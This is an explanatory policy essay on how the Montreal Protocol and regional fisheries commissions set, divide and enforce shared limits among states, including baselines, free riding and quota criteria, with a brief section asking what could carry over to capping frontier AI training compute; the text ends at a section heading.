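# Dividing a shared limit among sovereign states: the Montreal Protocol, regional fisheries bodies and what could carry over to frontier AI

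## Why dividing a limit is harder when no one is in charge

Governments sometimes need to limit the total amount of an activity that no single government fully controls. The Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty, limits chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and other chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, the part of the upper atmosphere that filters out harmful ultraviolet light. Regional fisheries bodies, which are organisations of states, limit catches from fish stocks that cross borders or live on the high seas, the waters outside any country's jurisdiction. In both settings, states agree on the total they will allow in a period, and each state takes a share.

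Within one country, dividing a limit is ordinary regulation. A fisheries ministry can set the year's catch, give each boat owner a portion, send inspectors to the docks and fine anyone who lands too much. An owner who dislikes his portion can complain or sue, but he cannot exempt himself from the limit. Iceland extended its claim over the surrounding sea from three miles to four in 1930, then to twelve in 1958, fifty in 1972 and two hundred in 1975. *International Cooperation and the International Commons* (Barrett 2000) credits the change with letting Iceland keep foreign fleets out and manage its fishery better. An international problem became a domestic one, and the same happened to most of the world's commercial fisheries once international law recognised 200-mile zones. Fish that swim between zones or out to the high seas remain an international problem, as does the atmosphere, because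 no government can fence off its portion.

### What treaty law leaves to consent

The starting rule between states is consent, as set out in the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969). Article 26 requires the parties to a treaty in force, the states that have agreed to it, to perform it in good faith. Article 34 says a treaty creates no obligation for a non-party without that state's consent, which Article 35 requires to be given expressly and in writing. A treaty rule can still bind non-parties if it becomes customary law, the general practice that states accept as binding, but it is difficult to picture a numerical quota for a named country becoming custom. Article 52 also makes void any treaty that a state obtains by an unlawful threat or use of force.

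By default, a treaty amendment also binds only the states that join it, so a state can keep to the old total while its neighbours adopt a lower one. States can write a different amendment rule into the treaty, but they have to consent to that rule first.

The general law's remedies for a breach seem ill-suited to a shared limit, because they mainly allow other states to exceed it too. Under Article 60, a party that the breach specially affects may suspend the treaty between itself and the offender, and the other parties may, if unanimous, suspend or end it altogether. Where one state's breach radically changes the position of every party, any party may suspend its own performance. A better remedy has to come from the treaty itself.

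Firms can count on a national court to enforce their contracts, but states have no equivalent for their treaties. Nobody can make an accused state defend itself at the International Court of Justice or bear the punishment if it loses, as the FAO (the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization) notes in a chapter on environmental treaties. Because states choose whether to join a treaty and then, in practice, whether to comply, Barrett concludes that a treaty that restrains its parties must be self-enforcing. Each party has to find the treaty worth keeping, given what the others will do if it breaks the treaty. This idea runs through most of the economics of treaties, and Barrett had already built formal models on it in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994).

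Fisheries law also generally lets states avoid limits they have not accepted. The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea obliges coastal states that share a stock to negotiate over it in good faith, but not to reach an agreement. If talks fail, the FAO explains, each state manages the fish in its own waters. Of eleven joint fisheries bodies in an FAO review, most let a member exempt itself from a conservation measure by objecting to it. One of the eleven, the Inter-American Tropical Tuna Commission, allowed no objections, but it took decisions only by unanimous agreement, so any member could block a measure.

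### Four tasks

Any regime that divides a limit must set the total, divide it, detect when anyone exceeds their share, and deal with those who stay outside. A national ministry rarely faces the last task, because its rules bind everyone in its jurisdiction. Among states, each task needs its own agreement and its own means of carrying it out.

*The Remarkable Story of the Montreal Protocol with Lessons for Cyberspace* (2024), a case study from the Stimson Center, a research institute in Washington, clearly shows all four. The parties accept dated limits on producing and consuming the controlled chemicals, with later dates for developing countries. They report their figures every year, and a committee of ten parties reviews compliance. They also restrict trade in the chemicals with non-parties. Detection is weaker than this suggests because states report on themselves, and the Stimson Center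 notes problems with both the timeliness and the verification of their reports.

Barrett argues that preventing states from leaving the work to others is harder than dividing a limit, though states quarrel most openly over division. If cooperation produces a gain overall, some set of shares, with payments from winners to losers where necessary, will leave every state better off than it would be with no deal, and negotiators can look for it. But each state could do better still by letting the others do the work. He faults the negotiators of the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, for focusing on targets and timetables while giving little thought to who would take part and what would hold them to their commitments.

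This argument seems logically right, but it may pass over the bargaining too quickly. When many divisions would leave everyone better off, each state has a reason to hold out for the one it likes best. International law offers no formula for choosing among them, only a standard of "equitable utilization" for shared resources, which, as Barrett notes, leaves open what is equitable. Bargaining over Pacific salmon was slow even though it involved only Canada and the United States, both had capable fisheries agencies, and neither doubted that cooperation would benefit them. They did not agree on a wider treaty until 1985, although according to the FAO account they had decided in the 1960s that their existing arrangement, which covered only the Fraser River, was too narrow.

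Barrett also argues that the third and fourth tasks are linked. A party can usually leave a treaty by giving notice, and then it has nothing to comply with. The worst cheating worth worrying about is a party behaving as if it had never joined. So a punishment large enough to keep states from staying out is also large enough to keep members from cheating, and smaller violations need only smaller punishments. On this view, participation is the main difficulty, and a treaty that secures it needs to do little more to secure compliance. The argument assumes that the other parties can see the cheating. Everyone knows which states have not joined a treaty, but a hidden factory or an unreported catch must be discovered before it can be punished.

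### A harm shared by all and a resource that users compete for

The four tasks take different physical forms for ozone and for fish. CFCs build up in the lower atmosphere after release, and winds spread them around the globe, according to the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA). Air motions then carry them up to the stratosphere, where they turn into reactive gases that destroy ozone. A tonne released in Ohio therefore does the same damage to the ozone layer as a tonne released in Guangdong. Depletion occurs worldwide, with the largest seasonal losses over the poles.

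Once substitutes existed, no level of CFC use was worth keeping, so the parties cut the total towards zero. Industrial countries had until 1996 to end production and consumption, and developing countries until 2010, with small exceptions. A share of a total that is falling to zero is temporary, so states argue about how fast each must give up its share and who pays for the substitutes.

A fish that one fleet catches is lost to every other fleet. Since a healthy stock replaces what a moderate catch removes, nobody wants the total catch to be zero. States must therefore keep setting a total and dividing it for as long as the fishery lasts. A larger share is worth having indefinitely, which gives them much more to fight over. Munro, Van Houtte and Willmann (2004), in *The conservation and management of shared fish stocks*, put shared stocks at as much as a third of the world's marine catch and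 conclude that managing them without cooperation leads almost invariably to overexploitation. One exception was Georges Bank in the 1980s, where Canada and the United States each fished scallops with essentially no effect on the other's returns, so neither needed a deal. For the hake that Angola, Namibia and South Africa share, by contrast, the case study that the FAO cites estimates that poor cooperation wasted about a quarter of the potential net economic benefit.

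Both problems invite free riding, which means benefiting from others' restraint without exercising any. Barrett treats them as versions of the prisoners' dilemma, a game in which each player does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. The game captures what the two problems share, but the temptation to free ride differs between them in ways that matter for treaty design.

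With CFCs, a state that stays outside the agreement avoids the cost of switching to substitutes and gets the same protection from ultraviolet light as everyone else. Its own emissions do harm, but that harm falls on the whole world, so the state bears only a small part of it. The other states' cuts still reduce total emissions, unless production merely moves to the state that stayed out.

A free rider in a fishery catches the fish that the others left in the water, so its fishing improves the more they hold back, and it can undo their effort completely. The FAO gives the example of two identical coastal states, A and B, that share a badly depleted stock. If A pays for a serious management programme, the stock recovers for a while, but B then catches more without paying anything, and the stock falls back to where it began, so A's money is wasted. B faces the same choice, so the expected outcome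 is that neither state acts, even though both know what they are losing.

This problem is worse on the high seas, because the free riders don't have to be neighbours. A foreign boat that fishes without permission inside a country's 200-mile zone is breaking the law, and the coastal state can chase it off. FAO's *The conservation and management of highly migratory and straddling fish stocks* explains that if the same boat ignores a regional body's rules on the high seas while flying the flag of a state outside that body, its fishing counts as "unregulated" rather than illegal. A 1995 UN agreement tries to close this gap by requiring states that join it to either enter the relevant regional body or follow its rules if they want to fish there. But the agreement is itself a treaty, so it binds only the states that consent to it.

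Two regional bodies had trouble with non-members before that agreement took effect. By 1995 the Northwest Atlantic Fisheries Organization was close to paralysis, and uncontrolled fishing by boats flagged to non-members was an important reason. Australia, New Zealand and Japan founded a commission for southern bluefin tuna in 1994, had some early success, and then found far more outside boats fishing the stock than they had expected. According to the FAO account, members of such a body reconsider what they gain from cooperating, and the arrangement may break down even if no member has cheated. Both cases illustrate this mechanism, but the bodies also had other problems, so it is unclear how much of the damage it caused.

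Free riding can also persist within a treaty that every state has joined. Barrett argues that states may achieve full membership by asking so little of each other that they all do too little. The Montreal Protocol has 198 parties, but its membership alone doesn't show how much restraint it produced.

### The question for frontier AI

A frontier AI developer is a company or state body that trains AI models at or near the highest capability reached so far. Training takes an enormous number of arithmetic operations, known as training compute and counted in FLOP (floating-point operations), which developers run on large numbers of specialised processors called AI chips. Governments could in principle cap training compute, or the chips that supply it, and divide the total. Each developer's home government can regulate it much as a ministry regulates boat owners. But the governments that matter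 most, the United States and China, are rivals, and no authority governs both. Ozone and fisheries negotiators used baselines (past levels of activity from which they calculated each state's share or cut), national quotas, and trade measures (restrictions on imports or exports in support of a limit). It is unclear which of these could work among developers whose home governments are rivals, and whether AI more closely resembles the ozone problem or the fisheries problem. An accident with a powerful model might harm everyone, as CFCs do, but a developer that limits its computing might simply give another an advantage, as a fleet that catches less leaves more fish for others.

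### What the different kinds of evidence can support

Treaty texts and commission rules are the best source on how these agreements are designed. They set out what the parties must report and which trade they must restrict, but they are not evidence that customs officers ever stopped a banned shipment.

Formal models test whether a treaty would hold if states had certain interests. Across the models in the FAO chapter on environmental treaties, the number of states that would sign a treaty and stay in it ranges from none to all, depending on what each model assumes about costs and benefits.

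The main difficulty with statistical studies is usually establishing cause. If parties to a treaty cut more than non-parties did, the treaty may have made them cut, or the states that could cut cheaply may have been the ones that joined. Barrett raises a similar doubt about the excellent record of compliance with treaties in general, which may mean that the obligations work or that governments agree only to what they would have done anyway. Researchers can sometimes separate the two explanations statistically, when they find a comparison in which the treaty changed and the states' own interests did not.

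Physical measurements can reveal violations even when governments do not report them honestly. In 2018, scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, which has been banned worldwide since 2010, were rising, although no party had declared the increase. Such measurements do not by themselves show why emissions had fallen earlier.

When the members of the southern bluefin tuna commission could not agree on a new total catch, Japan began what it described as experimental fishing, and in 1999 Australia and New Zealand took Japan to the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea. Such disputes show which clauses states rely on when they disagree. They are also a skewed sample, because governments rarely litigate when everyone keeps to their share.

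## How the Montreal Protocol divides its limits among states and firms

The Montreal Protocol sets each party's limits by taking what that party made and used in the past and lowering it by percentages that are the same for nearly all industrial countries. It does not list national quotas in tonnes, so a party's share depends heavily on how the treaty counts chemicals and which year it uses as the baseline.

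### What the treaty counts

Article 1 of the *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987), as amended, defines production as the amount of a controlled chemical a country makes, minus what it destroys by approved methods and what it uses as feedstock (raw material for other chemicals). Recycled chemicals do not count as production. Consumption is production plus imports minus exports. Both figures cover only chemicals in bulk, so the coolant inside an imported refrigerator counts against the country that filled the refrigerator.

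The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Protection of Stratospheric Ozone* (1995) acknowledges that "consumption" is a slightly misleading word. It refers to new supply in a country rather than use. A company could therefore make CFCs before the deadline, store them and sell them lawfully afterwards.

Under Article 3, a party then multiplies its tonnage of each chemical by the chemical's ozone depleting potential, which is the damage a tonne does to the ozone layer relative to a tonne of CFC-11, and adds up the results within each group of similar chemicals. The five CFCs in the original treaty form one group, with potentials from 0.6 to 1.0. Three halons, which are used in fire extinguishers, form another, with potentials from 3 to 10.

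Suppose that in 1986 a state made 100 tonnes of CFC-11 (ozone-depleting potential 1.0) and 50 tonnes of CFC-113 (0.8), imported 20 tonnes of CFC-12 (1.0) and exported 30 tonnes of CFC-11.

- Production: 100 × 1.0 + 50 × 0.8 = 140
- Consumption: 140 + 20 × 1.0 − 30 × 1.0 = 130

For 1994 the treaty limited consumption to 25 per cent of the 1986 level, which gives this state 32.5 weighted tonnes. It could consume 32.5 tonnes of CFC-12, about 40 tonnes of the less harmful CFC-113, or any mixture within the limit. OECD's *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997) points out that this freedom lowered the cost of the phase-out, because a country could start with the chemicals that were easiest to replace. A country could not make up for excess halons by cutting CFCs, since each group has its own limit.

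Grouping also kept industry from avoiding the limit by switching to similar chemicals. Scientists advising the negotiators in April 1987 attributed about 70 per cent of predicted ozone depletion to CFC-11 and CFC-12, but warned that a treaty covering only those two would fail if industry moved to CFC-114 or CFC-115, which were also long-lived and damaging, though barely in production.

### The 1986 baseline and the schedule of cuts

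The Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990) reprints the treaty as the parties first agreed it. Industrial countries had to hold CFC production and consumption at 1986 levels from mid-1989, then cut both to 80 per cent of those levels from July 1993 and 50 per cent from July 1998. At later meetings, the parties replaced these two cuts with much steeper ones. The consumption limits for the state in the example change as follows.

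| Year | Limit under the 1987 schedule | Limit under the tightened schedule |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 130 (100%) | 130 (100%) |
| 1994 | 104 (80%) | 32.5 (25%) |
| 1996 | 104 (80%) | 0 |
| 1999 | 65 (50%) | 0 |

Unusually, the cut to 50 per cent would take effect unless two thirds of the parties voting, representing at least two thirds of the parties' total consumption, decided otherwise. An April 1987 draft had included an alternative under which this second cut would happen only if a majority voted for it. The final text therefore let the cut go ahead even if the parties deadlocked.

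### Why the parties capped both production and consumption

The talks began in December 1986 under the UN Environment Programme, and the delegations disagreed about what to cap. According to UNEP's *Draft Report of the Ad Hoc Working Group* (1986), the United States proposed freezing "adjusted production", which was production plus imports, minus exports and anything destroyed, and then cutting it in stages by perhaps 95 per cent. Norway, Sweden and Finland proposed a variant of the American text. The European Community wanted to limit production by existing producers, possibly at 1986 levels, initially covering only CFC-11 and CFC-12.

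If every country joined, a cap on either production or consumption would limit the world total, since everything consumed has to be produced somewhere. Countries disagreed mostly about who would control a shrinking supply. Under a production cap alone, countries with factories could choose between supplying their own customers and exporting, while a country that relied on imports would have no guaranteed supply and no right to build a plant. One delegate in December warned that a freeze at 1986 production would give current producers a monopoly. A consumption cap alone would have given importers a fixed entitlement, which they could have filled from any supplier or from new factories of their own.

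The Community had a commercial reason to prefer the first arrangement. *Ozone Diplomacy* (2019), a student essay that draws on earlier histories of the talks, describes the Community as the world's largest producer and exporter of CFCs. In Senate testimony, Richard Benedick, the former chief American negotiator, called it the primary opponent of action and described governments in Europe, Japan and the Soviet Union as adamantly against controls (Benedick 2005). That is one side's account of its opponents, and the Community also argued on the merits. According to UNEP's *Report of the Ad Hoc Working Group* (1987), its delegate objected in February 1987 that adjusted production was too complicated to implement, and proposed a production freeze for producing countries and an import freeze for the rest.

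UNEP's *Report of the Ad Hoc Working Group* (1987) on the April session gives the Community's case in full. "What was not produced, could not be emitted," the Community's delegate argued, and restricting supply would raise prices and push every user towards substitutes. Governments could also enforce limits on a few factories more easily than on many users. These seem good reasons to cap production, but not reasons for importing countries to accept having no secure supply.

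A working group at that session combined Swedish and Community proposals into a draft compromise. The draft froze production and imports first, then cut production and consumption by the same percentage. The final treaty dropped the separate import freeze and capped both production and consumption from the start. According to the OECD, the double cap was a way to keep any one region from gaining a disproportionate commercial advantage.

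The compromise only partly answered the monopoly objection. An industrial country that made no CFCs in 1986 had a production baseline of zero, so it could not lawfully start making them for ordinary use. But existing producers kept this advantage only until the phase-out in 1996, and until then importing countries could import CFCs up to their own consumption limits.

### Clauses that bought consent

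A uniform percentage cut would have created serious problems for several governments whose participation the others wanted, so the treaty addresses each of those problems separately.

**Plants under construction.** The Soviet Union proposed leaving 1986 out of the text and referring only to years after the treaty took effect, which would have let countries expand first and count the expansion in their baselines. The treaty kept 1986, but Article 2.6 lets an industrial country add the output of unfinished plants to its 1986 production. The country had to have the plants under construction or contract before 16 September 1987, provide for them in national legislation before 1987 began, and finish them by the end of 1990. The added output could not lift its annual consumption above 0.5 kilograms per person. The clause names no country, but its terms fit the Soviet Union, which had written its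 factories into a five-year plan ending in 1990. The concession seems small, because it covered only plants already under construction or contract and capped what they could add.

**Transfers of production.** As limits fall, a factory may be allowed to produce too little to run economically. Article 2.5 lets one party transfer part of its production limit to another, provided their combined output stays within their combined limits. Two states with limits of 35 and 20 could close one plant and make all 55 in the other. The 1987 version allowed this only for parties that had produced less than 25,000 weighted tonnes of CFCs in 1986, but the current version is open to any party. Only industrial countries can transfer consumption limits, and only for HCFCs (a later group of substitutes) and if the country giving up its limit had low CFC consumption in 1989.

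**Joint fulfilment.** In April 1987 the European Community insisted that the other negotiators treat it as a single unit. Article 2.8 lets members of a regional economic integration organisation meet their consumption limits jointly, so one member can exceed its own limit if another stays far enough below. The organisation and all its member states must be parties to the treaty and must tell its secretariat how they will do this. The original clause covered only consumption, so each producing member kept its own production limit. The arrangement also let the Community report its trade with the outside world without tracking every shipment between its members.

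**Later deadlines for developing countries.** An Article 5 party is a developing country that consumes less than 0.3 kilograms of the original CFCs and halons per person a year. In 1987 such parties received ten extra years to meet each deadline. These terms were more generous than the April draft, which had offered exemptions of five or ten years to countries below 0.1 or 0.2 kilograms. An Article 5 party's baseline for these chemicals is its average consumption in 1995 to 1997 or 0.3 kilograms per person, whichever is lower. Industrial countries later brought forward their own end date for CFCs, which widened the gap to fourteen years.

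According to the OECD, negotiators judged the delay tolerable because these countries used so little. But the treaty allowed them to use much more. At 0.3 kilograms per person, a country of a billion people could have consumed 300,000 weighted tonnes a year. For comparison, world production of CFC-11 and CFC-12 in 1985 was about 780,000 tonnes. The parties therefore needed a way to keep large developing countries from using this allowance, and in 1990 they added a fund to help pay for substitutes.

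**Extra production for developing countries.** Developing countries could still buy the controlled chemicals while industrial countries cut output, and without extra supply some would have had reason to build their own plants. The treaty therefore allowed producers to exceed their limits to supply the "basic domestic needs" of Article 5 parties. In 1994 the margin was 10 per cent of 1986 production, so the state in the example could make 35 weighted tonnes for general purposes and up to 14 more for Article 5 parties. From 1996 the margin depended on how much each producer had made for those parties in 1995 to 1997. It fell to 80 per cent of that amount in 2003, 50 per cent in 2005, 15 per cent in 2007 and zero in 2010.

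**Essential uses.** The parties can approve production or consumption after a phase-out date for uses they agree are essential. The OECD lists small amounts for human health, laboratory procedures and solid rocket motors. The parties decide collectively, so a government cannot declare its own industry essential. The rules for the pesticide methyl bromide are looser. They allow exemptions for "critical" uses, and the limits do not apply to quarantine treatments.

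### Tightening the limits without new ratification

Most treaties would have required each government to ratify the steeper cuts. Article 2.9 instead lets the parties make them through an "adjustment". After an expert assessment, the parties can change the amount and timing of cuts for chemicals already controlled, or revise the ozone-depleting potentials. The secretariat must circulate a proposal at least six months before the meeting that will consider it. The parties must seek consensus and can vote only as a last resort. Unless they decide otherwise, the new limits bind every party, including any that voted against them, six months after formal notification.

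The original 1987 voting rule required the support of two thirds of the parties voting, representing at least half of the parties' total consumption, which gave the heaviest users great weight. The current rule requires two thirds overall, including a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the others, so neither group can impose cuts on the other. In practice, according to the OECD, the parties had always reached consensus up to 1997.

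A government consents to this procedure when it joins, and it cannot attach a reservation exempting itself. If it later loses a vote on a tougher schedule, it must comply or leave the whole treaty. It cannot escape the adjustment by quietly declining to ratify it. A government can withdraw only after four years under the original CFC limits, and it must give a year's notice.

Adjustments cannot add a new chemical or article. That takes an amendment, which binds only the parties that ratify it. The United Nations' *Handbook Montreal Protocol Ozone* shows that by the end of July 1993 the adjusted CFC schedule had already replaced the 1987 text, while only 65 parties had ratified the amendment agreed in London in 1990. Ratification can still take years. The parties agreed the Kigali Amendment, which covers hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), in October 2016. China accepted it in 2021, the United States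 ratified it in 2022, and about twenty states have not joined it.

### What a baseline rewards

A baseline taken from past use gives the largest shares to the heaviest users. If two countries with equal populations used 100 and 10 tonnes in 1986, a limit of 25 per cent of that use allows them 25 and 2.5 tonnes. Both must cut their use by three quarters, but the first may still use ten times as much as the second.

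Setting limits from a past baseline can also penalise early action. *Ozone Diplomacy* reports that the United States banned non-essential CFC aerosols in 1978 and cut that use by more than 90 per cent, while the European Community waited until 1980 to require a 30 per cent cut from 1976 levels. The American cuts had already lowered the country's 1986 baseline, whereas European firms could presumably meet some of the new cuts by giving up spray cans, one of the easier uses to replace.

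In 1986, Canada had proposed an alternative, a global limit on emissions divided among countries by a formula that gave 75 per cent weight to gross national product and 25 per cent to population. The weights presumably applied to each country's share of the world total, so a country with 2 per cent of world output and 20 per cent of the world's people would have received 6.5 per cent of the limit. A delegate from a developing country objected that the formula still discriminated against poor countries. The Canadian delegate replied that it was fair to all and would at first be hardest on the major producers. That initial burden on major producers may help explain why the proposal failed. Several delegations also doubted that governments could measure emissions accurately, since chemicals leak from equipment years after manufacture.

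When limits are based on past use, no one has to cut immediately, and governments can calculate the baseline from production and trade records. For CFCs, the unfairness to those who had used little was also temporary, because the limits fell to zero.

### HCFCs, HFCs and the choice of baseline years

Hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs) replaced CFCs in many uses and do much less damage to ozone. A baseline of past HCFC use alone would have left little room for countries that were just starting to switch. For industrial countries, the parties therefore set the consumption baseline as

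HCFC baseline = 1989 HCFC consumption + 2.8% of 1989 CFC consumption.

Both terms are in weighted tonnes, so the 2.8 per cent is larger than it looks. A country that consumed 130 weighted tonnes of CFCs in 1989 gained 3.64 weighted tonnes of HCFCs. HCFC-22, the most common HCFC, has an ozone-depleting potential of 0.055, so this amounts to about 66 actual tonnes. Heavy CFC users again received more, but here there was a practical reason, since they had more equipment to convert. Industrial countries' limits began at 100 per cent of the baseline in 1996 and fell to 65 per cent in 2004, 25 per cent in 2010, 10 per cent in 2015 and zero in 2020, apart from a small allowance until 2030, mainly for servicing old equipment. Their production baseline is the average of the consumption baseline and the same formula applied to production figures.

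HFCs do not destroy ozone, but they are strong greenhouse gases. The Kigali Amendment therefore weights them by global warming potential, the heating a tonne causes over a century relative to a tonne of carbon dioxide. Each country's baseline combines its average HFC use over three years with part of its HCFC baseline, again to leave room for switching from HCFCs to HFCs.

| Group | HFC years averaged | Part of HCFC baseline added | First limit | Final limit |
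|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most industrial countries | 2011–2013 | 15% | 90% from 2019 | 15% from 2036 |
| Industrial countries allowed a later start | 2011–2013 | 25% | 95% from 2020 | 15% from 2036 |
| Most developing countries, including China and Brazil | 2020–2022 | 65% | 100% from 2024 | 20% from 2045 |
| India, Pakistan, Iran, Iraq and six Gulf states | 2024–2026 | 65% | 100% from 2028 | 15% from 2047 |

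These baselines matter more than the CFC ones because the limits, as the last column shows, stop falling at 15 or 20 per cent and stay there unless the parties later adjust them. A country with a high baseline therefore keeps a larger share indefinitely.

The timing of the baseline years also differs between rich and poor countries. For industrial countries, the years were over, or nearly over, before anyone agreed to use them: 1986 for CFCs, 1989 for HCFCs and 2011 to 2013 for HFCs. Governments therefore couldn't go back and produce more to raise their baselines. Developing countries usually knew their years in advance. The 1987 treaty set 1995 to 1997 for CFCs, and the Kigali Amendment set 2020 to 2022 and 2024 to 2026 for HFCs. Choosing future years let poorer countries grow before their limits began, but it also gave them a reason to inflate their use during those years.

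A country could gain a lot by consuming more in the years that set its baseline. Suppose a country in the last group consumes an extra 100 units of HFCs in each of the three years 2024 to 2026. Its baseline rises by 100, so it may consume an extra 100 units a year from 2028 to 2031, 90 a year from 2032 to 2036, 80 a year from 2037 to 2041, 70 a year from 2042 to 2046 and 15 a year after that. The 300 units of extra use give it permission for 1,600 extra units by the end of 2046. This permission is valuable only if the country would otherwise reach its limit.

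The ceiling of 0.3 kilograms per person limited what a developing country could gain this way for CFCs, but the HCFC and HFC baselines have no such ceiling. In 2007 the parties gave countries less time to inflate their HCFC baselines by replacing the 1997 rule, a freeze in 2016 at the 2015 level, with a freeze in 2013 at the average of 2009 and 2010. Still, if a country inflated its HCFC use in those two years, 65 per cent of the resulting baseline carried over into its HFC baseline.

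The treaty text shows that the incentive exists, but not that any government acted on it. Rising figures in the baseline years would not prove this either, because developing countries' HCFC limits fell to 65 per cent in 2020 and 32.5 per cent in 2025, so many companies had to switch to HFCs during the years that set the HFC baselines. Better evidence would be output that rose faster than equipment sales could explain, or stocks that built up in the baseline years and shrank afterwards. For the group including India, the figures are still incomplete, since countries have until September 2027 to report their data for 2026.

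### From national limits to companies

The Protocol binds states, and each government decides how to pass its limit on to industry. The United States created company allowances for CFCs. EPA explains that it gave production allowances to firms that made the chemicals, and consumption allowances to both producers and importers, based on each firm's output and imports in the base years. Firms used up allowances when they produced or imported CFCs. They could also trade allowances with other American companies and, with restrictions, with companies in other countries that were parties to the Protocol.

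The United States based each firm's share on its past activity, as the treaty does for states, and newcomers had to buy allowances. Allowances went to firms operating in the United States, whoever owned them. Du Pont and Allied Signal received them, as did American subsidiaries of European groups, such as ICI Americas and Elf Atochem. A company with plants in several countries could therefore hold parts of several national limits.

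Most CFC allowances ended with the phase-out in January 1996, but EPA kept permissions for specific purposes, including exports to developing countries and essential uses. It also proposed letting anyone who destroyed old CFCs make or import 85 tonnes of new ones for every 100 tonnes destroyed. Six commenters objected, and some argued that the scheme undercut the message that CFCs were finished. EPA kept this ratio but restricted the credits to applicants the US government had nominated for an essential-use exemption, such as the one for the US Air Force's Titan rocket.

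The European Union also allocates HCFC quotas from a base year. The ten countries that joined in May 2004 brought companies whose past activity the existing allocation had not counted, so the Union had to decide which base year to use for them. *Substances depleting the ozone layer* (2022), a guide from the Institute for European Environmental Policy (IEEP), lists a separate 2006 regulation on the base year for those countries.

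## How fisheries bodies divide a catch

The Montreal Protocol sets most countries' limits with a few common formulas. Members of a regional fisheries body usually have to agree on a tonnage for each state, and they may have to renegotiate when the stock or the membership changes. They start from international law, which settles who may regulate fishing in which waters.

### Who has rights over which fish

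Under the 1982 Law of the Sea Convention, a state's rights depend on where its boats fish. As Haas, Goodman and colleagues explain in *Fact of fiction*, a coastal state has almost complete control over fishing within 12 nautical miles of its shore. In the rest of its 200-mile zone, it alone may fish and set the rules, though it can let foreign boats in, usually for a fee. On the high seas beyond, boats from any state, even a landlocked one, may fish if their governments meet their duties to conserve the stock and cooperate with other states.

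Tuna move between coastal states' zones and the high seas. A coastal state can limit the catch in its own zone without a regional body, so it gives up some freedom when it accepts a share from one. A distant-water state, whose fleet travels to fish, has no such right in anyone else's zone, but on the high seas the convention gives it the same freedom to fish as the coastal state. Both sides therefore have a sound legal argument in the talks, but neither argument determines how large each share should be.

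The United Nations (1995) Fish Stocks Agreement, in force since December 2001, directs states to settle these claims through regional bodies. Article 8 requires both coastal states and states that fish on the high seas to join the relevant body or apply its rules, and only states that do so may have access to the fish. In return, any state with a "real interest" in the fishery may join, and the members may not set terms that shut it out or discriminate against it.

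Under Article 10, members are to agree, "as appropriate", on shares of the catch or of fishing effort (boats, days or gear), and on how to accommodate newcomers. The agreement does not define a "real interest", and the right to join does not include a right to any particular share. In the OECD working paper *Quota Allocation in International Fisheries*, Cox (2009) finds that neither treaty gives further guidance on how to divide a catch, beyond general principles that any division should respect.

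### From scientific advice to a boat's quota

Scientists first estimate how much fishing the stock can sustain. The body's members then set a total allowable catch and divide it into national shares, and each government decides which of its boats may use its share.

The members don't have to follow the scientists' advice. Scientists advised catching no more than about 421,000 tonnes of Indian Ocean yellowfin tuna a year, the most the stock can sustain. In May 2026 the Indian Ocean Tuna Commission (IOTC) set the total at 436,867 tonnes for 2027 and 2028 in *On Establishing Interim Catch Limits for Yellowfin Tuna* (2026). This was still well below the 489,742 tonnes its members reported catching in 2024. The commission plans to replace bargaining over the total with a rule tested in advance by computer simulation, which supporters hope will leave less room for politics, according to Mongabay's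 *Indian Ocean tuna regulator eases yellowfin fishing curbs amid sustainability concerns* (2026).

Members can also agree on a total and then fail to divide it. PINA's *Pacific albacore catch limit set at 56,096 tonnes, but allocation unresolved* (2026) reported one such case in December 2026. The International Commission for the Conservation of Atlantic Tunas (ICCAT) has had the same trouble with yellowfin for much longer. It held a meeting solely on yellowfin shares in May 2026, according to its *Report of the Second Intersessional Meeting of Panel 1* (2026). Members again failed to agree in November, by which time catches had exceeded the total for twelve years, as Bylett (2026) reports in *Still no agreement for yellowfin tun allocation*. Without national shares, fleets can together exceed the total without any state exceeding a limit of its own, so there is no particular state to penalise.

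The regional body usually divides the catch only into national shares. A government can then give each boat a quota based on its past catch, sell quotas, or let its boats compete until they have used up the share. Whichever it chooses, it remains responsible for controlling the boats that fly its flag.

### The grounds on which states claim shares

Fisheries bodies usually start from past catch when they divide a limit, according to Cox. Like the Montreal Protocol's 1986 baseline, this favours the heaviest users, but in a fishery their advantage may last as long as the fishery does. A poor coastal state that had no industrial fleet in the years used to measure past catch may get very little, even if much of the stock lives in its waters.

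Such a state will prefer to divide the catch by where the fish live. This fits coastal states' rights over their own zones, but it is hard to measure where a migratory fish lives. In the Indian Ocean, according to IOTC's *Report of the 16th Technical Committee on Allocation Criteria* (2026), members accept that they lack the data to calculate directly how much tuna each zone holds. They are considering using each zone's area instead, adjusted for how rich each region is in fish.

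States also base claims on how much they rely on fishing, and the result can depend on how they measure this. At the February 2026 talks, one member wanted the committee to use absolute values rather than figures per person. A large country may have more fishers in total than a small island state while relying on fishing far less. Claims based on development concern fishing that a state hopes to do rather than fishing it does now. The Fish Stocks Agreement recognises developing states' special requirements, but Cox notes that it does not automatically entitle them to a share of high-seas fish.

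A state's compliance record is the only criterion for dividing a catch that the state can improve by behaving well. Using it to set shares would give members a reason to report honestly and control their boats. It could also disadvantage poorer states that break reporting rules because they cannot afford observers and data systems.

ICCAT puts all of these grounds in writing. Its first list was ICCAT (2001), and the current version, ICCAT (2015), has fifteen criteria. They include historical catches, the distribution of the stock between national zones and the high seas, the needs of coastal communities, the contribution of fishing to developing economies, and compliance records. To qualify for a share, a participant must belong to ICCAT or formally cooperate with it, and must be able to apply its rules and supply accurate data.

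The list gives no weights, so it cannot determine each state's share. States with different interests can also each find a criterion that supports their claim. A small island state can cite the one on economies that depend overwhelmingly on the sea, and a distant-water state can cite the one on the economic importance of a fishery to those who have habitually fished it. When ICCAT set catch limits for South Atlantic swordfish, it stated only that its approach reflected "the thrust" of the criteria (ICCAT 2012). Haas and colleagues report that the tuna bodies with written policies generally still settle shares by negotiation rather than by formula. The criteria probably narrow the argument by fixing who may take part and which reasons count, but the long deadlock over yellowfin suggests that they do little to resolve it.

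### A catch of 100,000 tonnes

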